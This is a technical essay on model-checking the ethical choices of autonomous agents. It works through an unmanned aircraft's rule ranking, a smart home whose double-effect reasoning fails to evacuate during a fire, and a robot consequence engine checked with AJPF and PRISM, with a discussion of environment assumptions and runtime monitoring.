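| Breaking the turn-right rule (rank 2) | Breaking the turn-right rule, breaking the low-flying rule, hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
| Breaking the low-flying rule (rank 2) | Breaking the low-flying rule, hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
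| Hitting objects on the ground (rank 3) | Hitting objects on the ground, hitting an aircraft |
| Hitting an aircraft (rank 4) | Hitting an aircraft |

In the simulated world, the intruder could appear or vanish at any moment, so each manoeuvre could succeed or fail. AJPF checked every order in which the agent might try the manoeuvres, and all four formulas held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

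The properties held because of which plans remained untried at each step. After the right turn fails, the agent selects the left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule. The two untried plans, the emergency landing and the return to base, both risk hitting an aircraft, an outcome on the list. If the left turn also fails, the agent returns to base, and the only untried plan still risks hitting an aircraft. If that fails too, the agent makes the emergency landing, and no untried plans remain for comparison.

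If the agent made the serious mistake of returning to base while it could still turn left, the aircraft formula would fail, since turning left doesn't risk a collision with an aircraft.

The low-flying formula is slightly stricter than the policy. The two traffic rules share rank 2, so a plan that broke only one would be as acceptable as a plan that broke only the other. But the turn-right rule is missing from the low-flying formula's list, so the check would fail if the agent chose to fly low when it could have turned left. This false alarm can't occur in the intruder scenario, where the only plan that breaks the low-flying rule also risks hitting an aircraft.

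All four formulas would hold on every run if the interpreter failed to record `concern` beliefs, much as an agent that ignored its sensor unit would have passed the 2011 check. A developer should also test for this fault. One way is to have AJPF check that the agent *never* believes `concern(right_rule)`. This check should fail, and the counterexample would be a run on which the agent breaks the rule.

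Dennis and colleagues added beliefs and belief rules purely for verification, but they consider this undesirable because the additions could affect how the program runs, for example by triggering a plan. If the developers remove the extra beliefs before flight, the aircraft no longer runs exactly the program that AJPF checked, which loses some of the benefit of checking real code. The alternative was to give AJPF a more expressive property language, but that was outside the scope of their project.

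Other researchers have since worked on such languages. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a logic by Priya and Rao that combines temporal operators with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. It also describes related work by Ghosh and Smith that uses an unmanned aircraft as its case study. AJPF could not use a prohibition operator alone to determine which plans the agent had passed over, so the interpreter would still have to record them.

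### What the four formulas miss

The four formulas are weaker than the plan order that Ethan is supposed to follow. In the low-fuel scenario, the agent should land on the road (ranks 4 and 2) rather than in the field with people (5 and 2) or the field with power lines (4, 3, 2 and 1). Suppose a faulty agent picks the field with power lines instead, and a developer checks the agent with formulas of the same form.

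| Concern the power-line field risks | Every untried plan must risk... | Field with people | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure (4) | Rank 4 or above | Yes (5) | Yes (4) |
| Objects on the ground (3) | Rank 3 or above | Yes (5) | Yes (4) |
| Low-flying rule (2) | Rank 2 or above | Yes (5) | Yes (4) |
| Own aircraft (1) | Rank 1 or above | Yes (5) | Yes (4) |

The faulty agent passes because each formula requires only that the other plans risk something at least as grave, and the road always does, since it endangers critical infrastructure. The power-line field endangers critical infrastructure too, so that risk shouldn't count against the road, but the formulas in effect compare only each plan's gravest violation and cannot cancel out the shared risk.

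The same gap exists in the intruder scenario. After the left turn fails, Ethan should return to base. An agent that tried the emergency landing first would still satisfy all four formulas, since the untried return to base risks hitting an aircraft and "aircraft" is on every list. Dennis and colleagues describe the prototype choosing correctly here, but checking their formulas would not have detected this error.

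The existing belief rule is enough to write a formula that catches the low-fuel error:

```
[] ((B(ua, concern(infrastructure)) && B(ua, concern(objects)))
     -> B(ua, others_violate([objects, people])))
```

If the selected plan endangers both infrastructure and objects on the ground, every untried plan must endanger either objects on the ground or people. Endangering infrastructure no longer counts, because the selected plan already does that. An agent that picks the power-line field while the road is available now fails, since the road endangers neither objects nor people. An agent that picks the road passes, because the road doesn't endanger objects on the ground, so the formula doesn't apply. It also passes if it later falls back on the power-line field when the only untried plan is the field of people.

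In general, for every concern that the selected plan risks, each untried plan must risk that same concern or a graver one *that the selected plan does not risk*. When every concern has its own rank, this requirement is equivalent to comparing the plans one concern at a time, starting with the gravest. Without the italicised condition, the requirement reduces to the original family of formulas.

Expressing the property with `others_violate` takes one formula for each combination of a concern and a set of graver concerns that the selected plan might also risk. Five concerns need 31 formulas, including the five in the original family. It would be neater to add a belief rule that compares the selected plan with each untried plan, rank by rank, and use a single formula requiring that the agent never believes a better plan was available. The rule could also count violations, which would be necessary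 if concerns shared a rank.

The developer would have to write this rule independently of the interpreter's comparison. If both used the same code, a mistake such as the "exactly one" condition in the printed plan order would affect both the choice and the check, and AJPF would report that the property held.

Dennis and colleagues write that "further similar properties" can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option, but they don't print any. Later descriptions leave out these further properties. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher say the result shows that Ethan violates a concern only when every other available option is worse, and *Formal Raising* credits the work with showing that verification can establish that an agent selects the most ethical plan. The four printed formulas don't support these statements, although the stronger ones would.

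### What is left to prove once people approve the rules

Even the stronger formulas assume that the ranking is correct. A certifier would like to know that the agent always does the right thing, but for many dilemmas nobody can write down what that is. Dennis and Fisher (2024) give the example of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. People disagree about whether to divert it, and small changes in the story change their minds.

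A common response is to leave the moral question to stakeholders, such as users and others the system affects. They can read an explicit ranking or a table of utilities and confirm that it matches their values. The developers then only need to apply it faithfully. In her 2021 slides, Dennis asks "So what is there to prove?" about a system whose rules the stakeholders have approved.

Dennis and Fisher answer with a fault they found while developing Juno, the agent that can reason with several ethical theories. Juno was controlling a simulated smart home, and when a fire broke out at night, the home was not evacuated.

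Juno gets its moral judgements from HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents), a reasoner that Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel had developed earlier. A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts and the possible consequences. It gives them utilities, and it includes *mechanisms*, which are rules for when each consequence occurs. The simplified smart home has these:

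```
lights_on          := turn_lights_on
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
danger_in_house    := fire
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

The mechanism for danger comes from Dennis's slides. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The 2024 paper lists no other utilities, so the rest can count as zero. Stakeholders would be unlikely to object to any of this.

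The home applied the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. In Dennis and Fisher's version, an action is permissible only if it meets all five conditions. The sensible choice is to turn on the lights and evacuate.

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating at night | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Both actions have utility 0 | Yes |
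| No intended consequence is bad | The model lists "lights on" (−1) as intended | No |
| Some intended consequence is good | The intended consequences are "lights on" (−1) and "people leave house" (0) | No |
| No bad consequence is the means to a good one | "Lights on" (−1) is the means to "people are safe" (+10) | No |
| The consequences add up to more than zero | −1 + 10 = 9 | Yes |

Dennis and Fisher trace the failure to the condition about means. To decide whether one consequence causes another, HERA checks what would happen if the first did not occur and everything else worked as before. If the lights are off at night, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe. The lights are therefore a cause of their safety. Having the lights on counts as bad, so the home would be using a bad thing as the means to a good one, which the principle forbids however large the benefit.

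The home's other options aren't permissible either, because their consequences don't add up to more than zero. If it orders an evacuation without turning on the lights, the total is zero because nobody can see to leave. Turning on the lights alone adds up to −1, and doing nothing adds up to zero. Since no option is permissible, Juno falls back on its default action, which is to do nothing.

The two conditions about intention fail because of how the simplified model lists intended consequences. A developer could fix both by listing "people are safe" as intended and removing "lights on" from the list, but the problem with means would remain. Dennis and Fisher are leaning towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of having the lights on. The electricity use then has the value −1, and the lights are neutral. In HERA's imagined world without the electricity use, the lights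 are still on and people still get out, so the bad consequence is now a side effect.

That repair works, but it is odd. Nothing about the house or anybody's values has changed, and a real lamp that uses no electricity gives no light. Whether the home saves the family from the fire depends on whether a programmer wrote one consequence or two. Stakeholders would be unlikely to notice this detail in a document they were asked to approve. Even the developers missed it, and Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped the conditions of the principle. The 2021 Juno paper reports that its authors could not agree on a satisfactory solution.

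An ordinary test could have missed it too. During the day, people can see without the lights, so the bad consequence never arises, and the home would evacuate once its list of intended consequences was correct.

### Checking the house in every context

The 2021 paper on Juno by Dennis and colleagues describes how AJPF can check a home like this one in all its contexts. A context changes Juno's default values whenever the agent's beliefs satisfy the context's guard, such as "it is night and people are awake". Daytime, for example, adds the background fact that people can see. A fire adds danger in the house and removes the small default penalty for leaving.

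In each reasoning cycle, Juno takes in new percepts, checks which guards hold, resets its values to the defaults and applies the changes for each active context. It then builds a new HERA model from the result. HERA returns the permissible actions, and Juno selects one and carries it out. Dennis and colleagues built this cycle in the MCAPL framework, so AJPF can run it like any other agent program. AJPF varies the facts that make guards true or false, so it covers every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they might change.

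They tried two ethical theories. The utilitarian home picks the option whose consequences have the highest total utility. The Kantian home follows the principle that nobody may be used merely as a means, which in HERA requires that anyone affected by a step towards a goal also benefit from a goal. The two homes differ over when to turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. The utilitarian home does so both when the parent wants to watch television and when the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, but the Kantian home does so only for the wrapping, because the children will benefit from the presents.

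For both homes, AJPF proved the property

```
[] (B(home, fire) -> <> D(home, evacuate))
```

where D means that the agent has attempted the action. Whenever the home believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate. The proof for the Kantian home depends partly on utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian principle can only veto actions, and on a quiet evening it would allow an evacuation as readily as turning on the lights, so Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions that remained. They did not report a proof for double effect, under which the original smart home would have failed.

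The property is a minimum requirement. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a home that waited an hour before trying to evacuate would satisfy it. A home that ordered everyone out in the dark would also satisfy it, because the formula covers only the attempt to evacuate. A second formula could require that whenever the home tries to evacuate, it believes either that it is daytime or that the lights are on.

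Dennis and colleagues don't give a running time or a number of states for this check, but they do estimate the time needed for a single turn of reasoning. Evaluating a guard takes time proportional to its length. Building the HERA model takes time polynomial in the number of actions and consequences, and the slowest part, working out which consequences are goals of which actions, is cubic. These estimates are encouraging for a home that has to react to a fire, but they don't cover AJPF's search through all possible sequences of contexts.

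The check would be most useful after someone changes the values. Dennis and colleagues expect users to do this themselves, for instance when parents change their minds about screen time. In their example, safety is worth 50, and being awake at night carries a penalty of 1. Suppose a tired parent raises that penalty to 60, and an evacuation wakes everyone up. The utilitarian home would now leave the family in bed during a fire. AJPF would return a run with a fire at night as a counterexample, which would show the parent the effect of the new setting.

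### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher sort the properties from their work into two categories. Properties in one category establish that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the option the theory ranks least unethical. This category includes the formulas for the intruder scenario and a later check that a robot breaks one of Asimov's laws only when its alternatives break a more important one.

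Properties in the other category establish that the developers have chosen the right rules. The developers pick a scenario in which they know what the agent should do and check that it does it. The scenario can be as general as a fire in the house or as specific as the 2024 version of the low-fuel landing, which uses only the four general concerns and adds an empty field to the three original sites. Dennis and Fisher had AJPF try every combination of available sites, of which there are 15 with at least one site. They checked, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. With beliefs for the chosen site and the available sites, the formula could look like this:

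```
[] (B(ua, landing(road)) -> ~B(ua, available(empty_field)))
```

A failed check can be as useful as a passed one. Suppose the developers also required that the aircraft land among the power lines only if the road was unavailable. The general concerns give the agent no basis for choosing between those two sites, so AJPF could find a run in which the agent chose the power lines. The agent would have followed its policy, so the developers would know that the policy lacked a distinction they cared about.

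The smart home shows why a developer needs both categories. Its reasoner applied the principle of double effect exactly as written, so it would have passed a check on its reasoning alone. Only a property about fires and evacuations could expose the problem. Dennis and Fisher compare the two categories to the engineering distinction between verification (did we build the system correctly?) and validation (did we build the correct system?). In 2018, they similarly distinguished errors in implementing a set of rules from failures to write rules that reflect our values.

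In her slides, Dennis splits the second category in two. *Sanity checks* cover overriding safety concerns and legal limits, while *scenario probing* explores particular cases. The distinction helps in deciding what to check first, because people are more likely to agree that a home should be evacuated during a fire than to agree on which field an aircraft should land in.

### The case for asking people

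Dennis and Fisher's example shows that approval of a model isn't enough. It is a weaker argument against elicitation, the broader practice of turning what stakeholders want into requirements. Someone has to supply the expected answer in each scenario, and stakeholders are the obvious people to ask. A parent who would never spot a problem with the causal role of a light switch could tell a developer at once that the home should evacuate its occupants during a fire at night.

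Elicitation can also include its own formal checks. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), eight stakeholders, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote rules for nine systems, among them a robot that helps people dress. The rules use a restricted language close to English. One requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed.

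A tool translates the rules into logic and searches for several kinds of fault. Two rules may conflict in some situation, as when one requires a robot to keep a fallen patient company and another forbids this once the robot has called for support. A rule may be redundant. A set of rules is *insufficient* if a system could obey all of them and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent, and *overly restrictive* if the system can't do something the stakeholders want without breaking a rule.

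The last of these is the fault in the smart home. To find it, a stakeholder describes a desirable event, such as people leaving a burning house at night, and the tool searches for a sequence of events that includes it and obeys every rule. If no such sequence exists, the tool highlights the clauses responsible. The tool couldn't have checked the smart home as it stood, because the principle of double effect is not a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". But its users ask much the same question as Dennis and Fisher do with their scenarios, and can ask it before anyone has written the agent.

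The stakeholders wrote 233 rules, in which Feng and colleagues report 62 issues. This supports both sides, since careful people with relevant expertise wrote rules that did not do what they wanted, as Dennis and Fisher would expect, and a better elicitation process found the problems. This evidence is limited, however, because the stakeholders were also authors of the paper and had more time and goodwill for the tool than a busy doctor or a homeowner would have.

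The tool's explanations may matter as much as its logic. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. The earlier version had made the cause of a conflict hard to find among irrelevant readings, and the new one removed more than 80 per cent of them. All four resolved problems faster with the new version, although some of the gain came from a better editor. Explanations of insufficient rules improved less. When the tool pointed to more than four rules that might need changing, it was hardly more helpful than reading the whole list.

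Some researchers use conflicts between values to decide what to ask people. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes starting with a cautious set of assumptions about what stakeholders value, then using formal analysis to find traffic scenarios in which those values clash. Because designers can't foresee every value or conflict, it also suggests looking for more while the system is running. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) also notes that stakeholders may interpret the same value differently and that a value's implications often emerge only after deployment.

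Neither elicitation nor model checking determines whose values should count. In the ethics statement of the 2021 Juno paper, Dennis and colleagues ask who is consulted, who is left out, and when society's values should override an individual's. A proof that the agent follows its policy would be just as valid if the policy reflected the wishes of only one group.

Dennis and Fisher accept that rigorous elicitation might have prevented the smart home's failure, but they argue that such elicitation is not always possible. A system may keep learning its users' values after the developers have finished their interviews. They suggest that such a system could store what it learns as explicit rules, check them against standard scenarios while in use, and warn someone if the user's preferences seem to conflict with standard ethics. People would still have to agree on those scenarios and the right answer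 to each.

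## Modelling the world the agent is checked against

The verification environment, the code that stands in for the outside world, determines the situations in which AJPF can test a formula. It can simulate a small world, with places and movement, and derive the agent's inputs from what happens there, or it can give the agent every combination of inputs, including ones that no real world could produce. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried both on a *consequence engine*, a component that Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory had designed to let a robot protect people.

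### A robot that heads people off

Winfield's group began with a thought experiment. A robot is moving towards a hole in the ground, and so is a person to its right. The robot can stand still, go ahead to the left, go straight ahead into the hole, or go ahead to the right and bump into the person. A robot that only avoided accidents would stand still or go left, and the person would fall in. But a low-speed collision would do the person less harm than the fall.

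To find this option, the robot has to predict what will happen to the person as well as to itself. The consequence engine does this by simulating the robot and its surroundings for each action the robot could take next. According to Robohub, it ran twice a second and could simulate about 30 actions each time. Like Arkin's governor, it blocks actions and lets the robot's controller choose among the rest, though if it blocks all but one, it has in effect made the choice.

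The group tested the engine on e-pucks, small, simple wheeled robots. The hole was a marked area of the floor, and the researchers gave the rescuing robot its position. Another e-puck played the person. It couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved to avoid collisions, so the rescuer could divert it by getting in its way. With one "human", the rescuer succeeded every time.

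The researchers then added a second "human", so that both headed for the hole at about the same time. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) reports 33 runs. The robot rescued one human in 16 runs, both in 3 (9 per cent) and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58 per cent.

In the 14 failures, the robot had enough time to save someone. The videos showed it setting off towards one human, noticing the other, changing course, and reaching neither. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attributed this to a lack of memory, since the robot made each decision afresh. They thought making it stick to its first decision would be just as bad. They also chose not to give it a rule for picking between the two humans, partly because Winfield believes ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

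### Filtering the actions

The e-pucks ran a Python program, and AJPF runs only Java, so Dennis and colleagues wrote a new consequence engine in Java. This lost some of the advantage of checking real code, because the program they checked had never controlled an e-puck. It also chose actions differently from the Python program, which gave each action a single weighted total based on the distance to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the humans and how close the robot would come to them. The Java program used the simpler scheme that Winfield's group described in the abstract, which scores an outcome 0 if the actor is safe, 4 if it collides with something and 10 if it falls into the hole.

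The new engine has a list of the types of actor in order of precedence, here humans and then robots. It starts with the humans, adds up their predicted scores for each action, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

```
keep(h, A) = { a in A : total(h, a) <= total(h, b) for every b in A }
```

Here *A* is the set of actions still under consideration, and total(*h*, *a*) is the sum of the scores for all actors of type *h* if the robot takes action *a*. The engine then applies the same filter to the remaining actions, using the robot's scores.

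The middle columns of this table show the scores Winfield and colleagues gave for the thought experiment. The last two columns are for a hypothetical case where the person has stopped short of the hole and is in danger only if the robot hits them.

| Action | Human, heading for hole | Robot | Human, standing still | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
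| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the person is heading for the hole, the human filter leaves only "ahead right", and the robot filter has nothing more to remove. If the engine applied the robot filter first, it would keep "ahead left" and "stand still", and the person would fall into the hole whichever it chose.

When the person is standing still, the human filter removes "ahead right" and the robot filter removes "straight ahead". The controller can then choose whichever of the two remaining actions brings the robot closer to its goal.

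This case also shows an advantage over the rule that Winfield's group had published. Under that rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot may take any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it may take any action with the least bad outcome for the human. Here the human is not equally safe under all four actions, because one leads to a collision. Read literally, the rule then lets the robot drive straight into the hole, since that does the human no harm. The filter for the robot's own scores rules this out.

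Because the precedence is strict, any difference in the human total, however small, outweighs the destruction of the robot. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that might reasonably save itself by coming a little too close to someone, which their engine cannot allow. The engine also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, whereas Ethan can have a separate policy for each phase of flight.

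An early version of the engine considered only the worst outcome for each type of actor, according to Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), a working note published during the project. Suppose two people are heading for the hole and the robot can reach only one of them. The worst human outcome is a fall whether or not the robot acts, so that version would give the robot no reason to help. The later version adds up the scores, so a rescue scores 14 (one fall and one collision) and doing nothing scores 20 (two falls).

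However, adding scores lets many small harms outweigh a grave one, which can't happen with Ethan's ranks. Three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid colliding with three. This can't happen in the case study, which has only two people.

### A world of 25 squares

For the first check, Dennis and colleagues put the engine in a simulated world. They couldn't reproduce the arena exactly, because AJPF needs a finite number of states, so they used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side, and the robot's goal lies beyond the hole. At each time step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

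AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because on some runs a human does. Human 2 may be one step from falling, with the hole directly between them and the robot, so the robot would fall in before it could reach them.

The robot gets into this position through its own first move. No human has moved yet, so it cannot tell that anyone is in danger. It always goes to the same far corner, which is one of the safe squares closest to its goal. The engine predicts the results of only one action at a time, so it can't foresee that a harmless move now will leave the robot unable to help later. Dennis and colleagues list this among the engine's limitations.

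A fairer requirement is that the robot saves people when it can. To express this, Dennis and colleagues made the environment supply two more facts about each human, namely whether they were in danger and whether the robot had a safe path to them. The robot's program did not use these facts, so adding them could not change its behaviour. AJPF then proved a formula about human 1, which appears below as the paper prints it and as its wording implies:

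```
Printed:   [] (B(r, danger(h1)) && B(r, path_to(h1)))
              -> [] ~B(r, h1(hole))

Intended:  [] ((B(r, danger(h1)) && B(r, path_to(h1)))
              -> [] ~B(r, h1(hole)))
```

The brackets in the printed formula limit the first "always" to the two conditions. The formula therefore means that *if human 1 is in danger and reachable at every moment of the run*, the robot never believes that human 1 has fallen. But nobody appears to be in danger at the start, so the condition is false on every run and the formula is true whatever the robot does, even if it never moves.

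The paper's explanation begins "it is always the case that if", which puts the whole implication inside the first "always". Bracketed that way, the formula means that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and reachable, it will not believe at any later point that human 1 has fallen. This is a useful result, and the printed formula probably contains a typing error.

Dennis and colleagues proved the same property for human 2, which they had not necessarily expected. If both humans were in danger and reachable at once, the robot would have to abandon one, and one of the two formulas would fail. On this grid, whenever both humans moved towards the hole together, the hole blocked the robot's path to human 2, so the formula for human 2 required nothing of the robot in those cases. The robot therefore never faced the dilemma that had made the e-pucks dither.

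### How often human 2 falls

AJPF checks whether a property holds on every run. To calculate how often a property fails, Dennis and colleagues exported the model AJPF had built to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They report that human 1 never falls into the hole and that human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875.

The project's notes suggest that the figure for human 2 is the wrong way round. In the PRISM log of 6 October 2014, 0.71875 is the answer to this query:

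```
P=? [ G (!brobothuman2hole) ]
```

According to *The P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual, `P=?` gives the probability that a run satisfies the property in the brackets, and `G` means that something is true in every state of the run. The exclamation mark means "not". So 0.71875 is the probability that human 2 never falls, as far as the robot believes, and the probability of a fall is 0.28125, or 9 in 32.

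The mistake would have been easy to make. The query for human 1 uses `F`, which means "eventually", to compute the probability of a fall, and the result is 0. Anyone who assumed that both queries computed the probability of a fall would have described the results as the paper does. A later run could have given the same five digits for the opposite question, but that seems unlikely.

The log also shows the effect of adding up the scores. In a run on 30 September, before the change, human 1 had a 0.125 probability of falling. After the change, that probability was 0, and the probability for human 2 was the same as before.

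Even with the correction, the grid gives very different results from the e-pucks:

| Result | E-pucks | Grid, according to the PRISM log |
|---|---|---|
| Neither human falls | 3 of 33 runs (9%) | 72% |
| One human falls | 16 of 33 runs (48%) | 28% |
| Both humans fall | 14 of 33 runs (42%) | 0% |

Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one time step. The humans also behave differently. In the arena, they drove steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their starting times and directions determined who could be saved. On the grid, a coin toss decides at each step whether a human moves or stays put. The robot's program also stops when it reaches the goal, so a human still heading for the hole at that point probably counts as safe.

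The simulated robot's speed also prevents it from dithering. An e-puck dithers because a rescue takes time, and it can reverse its decision before the rescue is complete. On the grid, a rescue takes one step, so the robot can't abandon it halfway. The model therefore leaves out the fault that caused all the total failures in the arena, and checking formulas on this grid could not have revealed it.

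PRISM's figures also depend on a translation. The notes mention a bug in the export that gave the final states of a run the properties of the states before them. Dennis worked around it by listing the options in a particular order. Program model checking avoids translation errors like this, but they become possible again when a developer passes the results to another tool.

### Every combination of outcomes

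For the second check, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid, the robot and the humans, and checked the consequence engine by itself. AJPF's formulas refer to beliefs, and the engine had none, so they first changed it to record as beliefs the predicted outcomes of every action and the actions it had selected.

The new environment offered the engine four abstract actions, called a1 to a4. When the engine queried an action's results, the environment returned a random subset of four possible outcomes rather than simulating the action. The four outcomes were that the human falls into the hole, the robot falls into the hole, the human is in a collision, and the robot is in a collision. Each action therefore had 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, and AJPF explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions.

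One of the properties it proved is that if the engine selects a1 and predicts that a1 will lead to the human falling into the hole, it predicts the same for all the other actions:

```
[] ((B(ce, sel(a1)) && B(ce, outcome(a1, human(hole))))
     -> (B(ce, outcome(a2, human(hole)))
         && B(ce, outcome(a3, human(hole)))
         && B(ce, outcome(a4, human(hole)))))
```

Another property covers the robot's own safety. If the engine selects a1 and predicts that the robot will fall into the hole, every other action must lead to the human falling, the robot falling, or the human being in a collision. Dennis and colleagues proved similar properties for the remaining outcomes and concluded that the engine follows the order of priorities they intended.

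An engine that put the robot before the human would fail the check. If a1 let the human fall and a2 only caused the robot to collide, such an engine would select a1, and the first formula would fail.

They would miss subtler errors, for the same reason that the four formulas for the intruder scenario did. Suppose that a1 causes a collision for the human and drops the robot into the hole, while a2 causes only the collision. The engine should select a2. A faulty engine that selected a1 would still pass, because the second formula allows a1 if a2 causes a collision for the human, even when a1 causes the same collision.

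The two printed formulas also apply only when the engine selects a1, so they could miss a fault that depends on an action's place in the list, such as one that appears only with a4. The project's notes list equivalent checks for the other three actions as a possible next step.

Checking every combination was slow. According to Verifiable Autonomy, the first of these properties took almost two hours, whereas each formula for the intruder scenario took less than half a minute.

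In return, the result holds for any robot and any surroundings, provided that the simulator gives its predictions in terms of these four outcomes. A result from the grid holds only for a robot that can cross the room in one step. But the check in isolation can't show that anyone will be saved, or even that the robot will reach its goal, because it doesn't model movement.

As with Ethan's planner, the engine can't take account of a fall that the simulator fails to predict. This check also wouldn't have revealed the dithering, because the formulas cover only one choice at a time. A robot that turns towards one human and half a second later towards the other may be making a defensible choice each time, even though the sequence is faulty. To find this fault, a developer would need an environment in which movement takes time and a formula that covers several decisions, such as a requirement that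 the robot finish a rescue it has started unless the person is already safe.

### From measurements to yes-or-no facts

Both environments supplied the engine with yes-or-no facts, such as whether a human would fall into the hole. These were easy to work out on the grid, where a line-drawing algorithm listed the squares the robot would cross to reach a new position. The environment predicted that the robot would fall in if those squares included the hole, and that it would collide with any human on one of them. It also predicted that any human on a square next to the hole would fall in.

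A real robot works with positions and speeds instead of squares, and other software has to turn them into the same facts. Someone must decide how close to the hole a person can be before they count as in danger. If the limit is 20 centimetres, a person 21 centimetres away counts as safe even if they are moving quickly.

AJPF doesn't need the limit, because it tries both answers. This covers the agent's response to both correct and mistaken reports, but doesn't show which reports are correct, so developers have to separately test the software that produces them. They also need to make sure the facts are detailed enough for the decision. If the robot must treat a running person differently from a walking one, but the software reports only "person in danger", an environment built from that fact can't test whether the robot does so.

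### False alarms and false assumptions

The check of the engine in isolation used an *unconstrained* environment, which supplies every combination of inputs. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such an environment when checking any agent of this kind. The developer reads the agent's program to find which percepts the agent can react to, and the model checker then tries all combinations of them. A property that holds on every run in this environment also holds on every run that could really happen, because the checker has tried any percepts the real world could produce.

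The drawback is false alarms. For example, the formulas from the 2011 Rules of the Air study required the agent to turn left if an approaching aircraft intended to go left, and right if it intended to go right. An unconstrained environment would sometimes report both intentions at once. The agent can't turn both ways, so one of the formulas would fail, and AJPF would return a counterexample based on a situation that can't occur.

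Properties that require something to happen eventually are especially prone to false alarms. The agent in the intruder scenario waits for a set time to find out whether its turn has worked. An unconstrained environment includes a run in which the timer never goes off, so the agent waits forever. A formula requiring the agent to eventually try something else would fail, even though its program has no fault.

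A developer can remove these runs with a *constrained* environment, which leaves out some combinations. Here it would never report two intentions at once, and the timer would always go off in the end. Alternatively, the developer can keep the unconstrained environment and put the assumption into the formula:

```
([] ~(P(intends_left) && P(intends_right))) -> property
```

The property must hold on every run in which the sensor unit never reports both intentions. Dennis and colleagues prefer to state assumptions like this one as explicit logical hypotheses, because a certifier can read them and ask whether they are true. Constraining the environment instead saves AJPF from searching the excluded runs.

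Some assumptions concern consistency more than physics. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked a humanoid robot that compares plans by how dangerous they are. They had to assume that these comparisons were transitive, which rules out a cycle of three plans in which each is more dangerous than the next.

Other assumptions that look just as safe can be wrong. An aircraft can't turn left and right at the same time, but a sensor unit can report that it is doing so, for example if its camera and radar disagree or if it adds a new report before deleting the old one. The agent could then receive a combination in flight that the developer had excluded as impossible, and its behaviour would depend on the order its plans happened to be in. AJPF would have given no warning, because it never tried that case.

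The developer must therefore decide whether each counterexample shows a fault in the agent or an impossible input. The second answer is tempting because adding an assumption takes one line and makes the check pass, whereas repairing the agent may take days. A sensible procedure is to start with no constraints and add an assumption only when a counterexample calls for it, so that each assumption comes with a record of the behaviour it excludes. It may be better to add a plan for handling the two conflicting reports than to assume they never occur.

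The grid is heavily constrained, but nobody arrived at its constraints this way. In the Java code, people only stand still or walk towards the hole, and a robot can cross the room in one step. Most of these assumptions were false in the arena where the e-pucks ran. The simulation was still useful because it exposed the poor first move, which the check in isolation could not have done, since the abstract actions were not tied to places.

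### Watching the assumptions in flight

If a proof depends on assumptions about the world, there should be a way to detect when they stop being true. Angelo Ferrando and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, proposed using one specification of the assumptions for both verification and monitoring. The developer uses a notation called *trace expressions* to specify which sequences of events the environment may produce. The researchers' software uses this specification to generate a verification environment for AJPF that supplies only the permitted sequences. A *runtime monitor*, a program that follows events while the system is running, uses the same specification and reports any sequence that it does not permit.

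For the approaching aircraft, the specification could permit a report of "intends left" only when no report of "intends right" is in force. AJPF would then never check the agent with both reports in force. In flight, the monitor would receive the same reports as the agent. If "intends left" arrived while "intends right" was still in force, the monitor would report a violation.

After a violation, the proof no longer covers what the agent does next, though the agent may have done nothing wrong. The designers have to decide how the aircraft should respond, for example by handing control to a remote pilot or switching to a simpler program. There may be little time to respond, because the monitor detects a violation only once it has happened, perhaps with another aircraft already approaching.

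Using a single specification for both the verification environment and the monitor prevents a mismatch that could easily arise if different programmers wrote them. It also helps expose mistakes in the assumptions. AJPF may raise false alarms during development if the specification permits too much, and if it permits too little, the monitor will report a violation when a missing case occurs. Running the monitor during simulations and test flights would reveal some of these missing cases before anyone relied on the proof.

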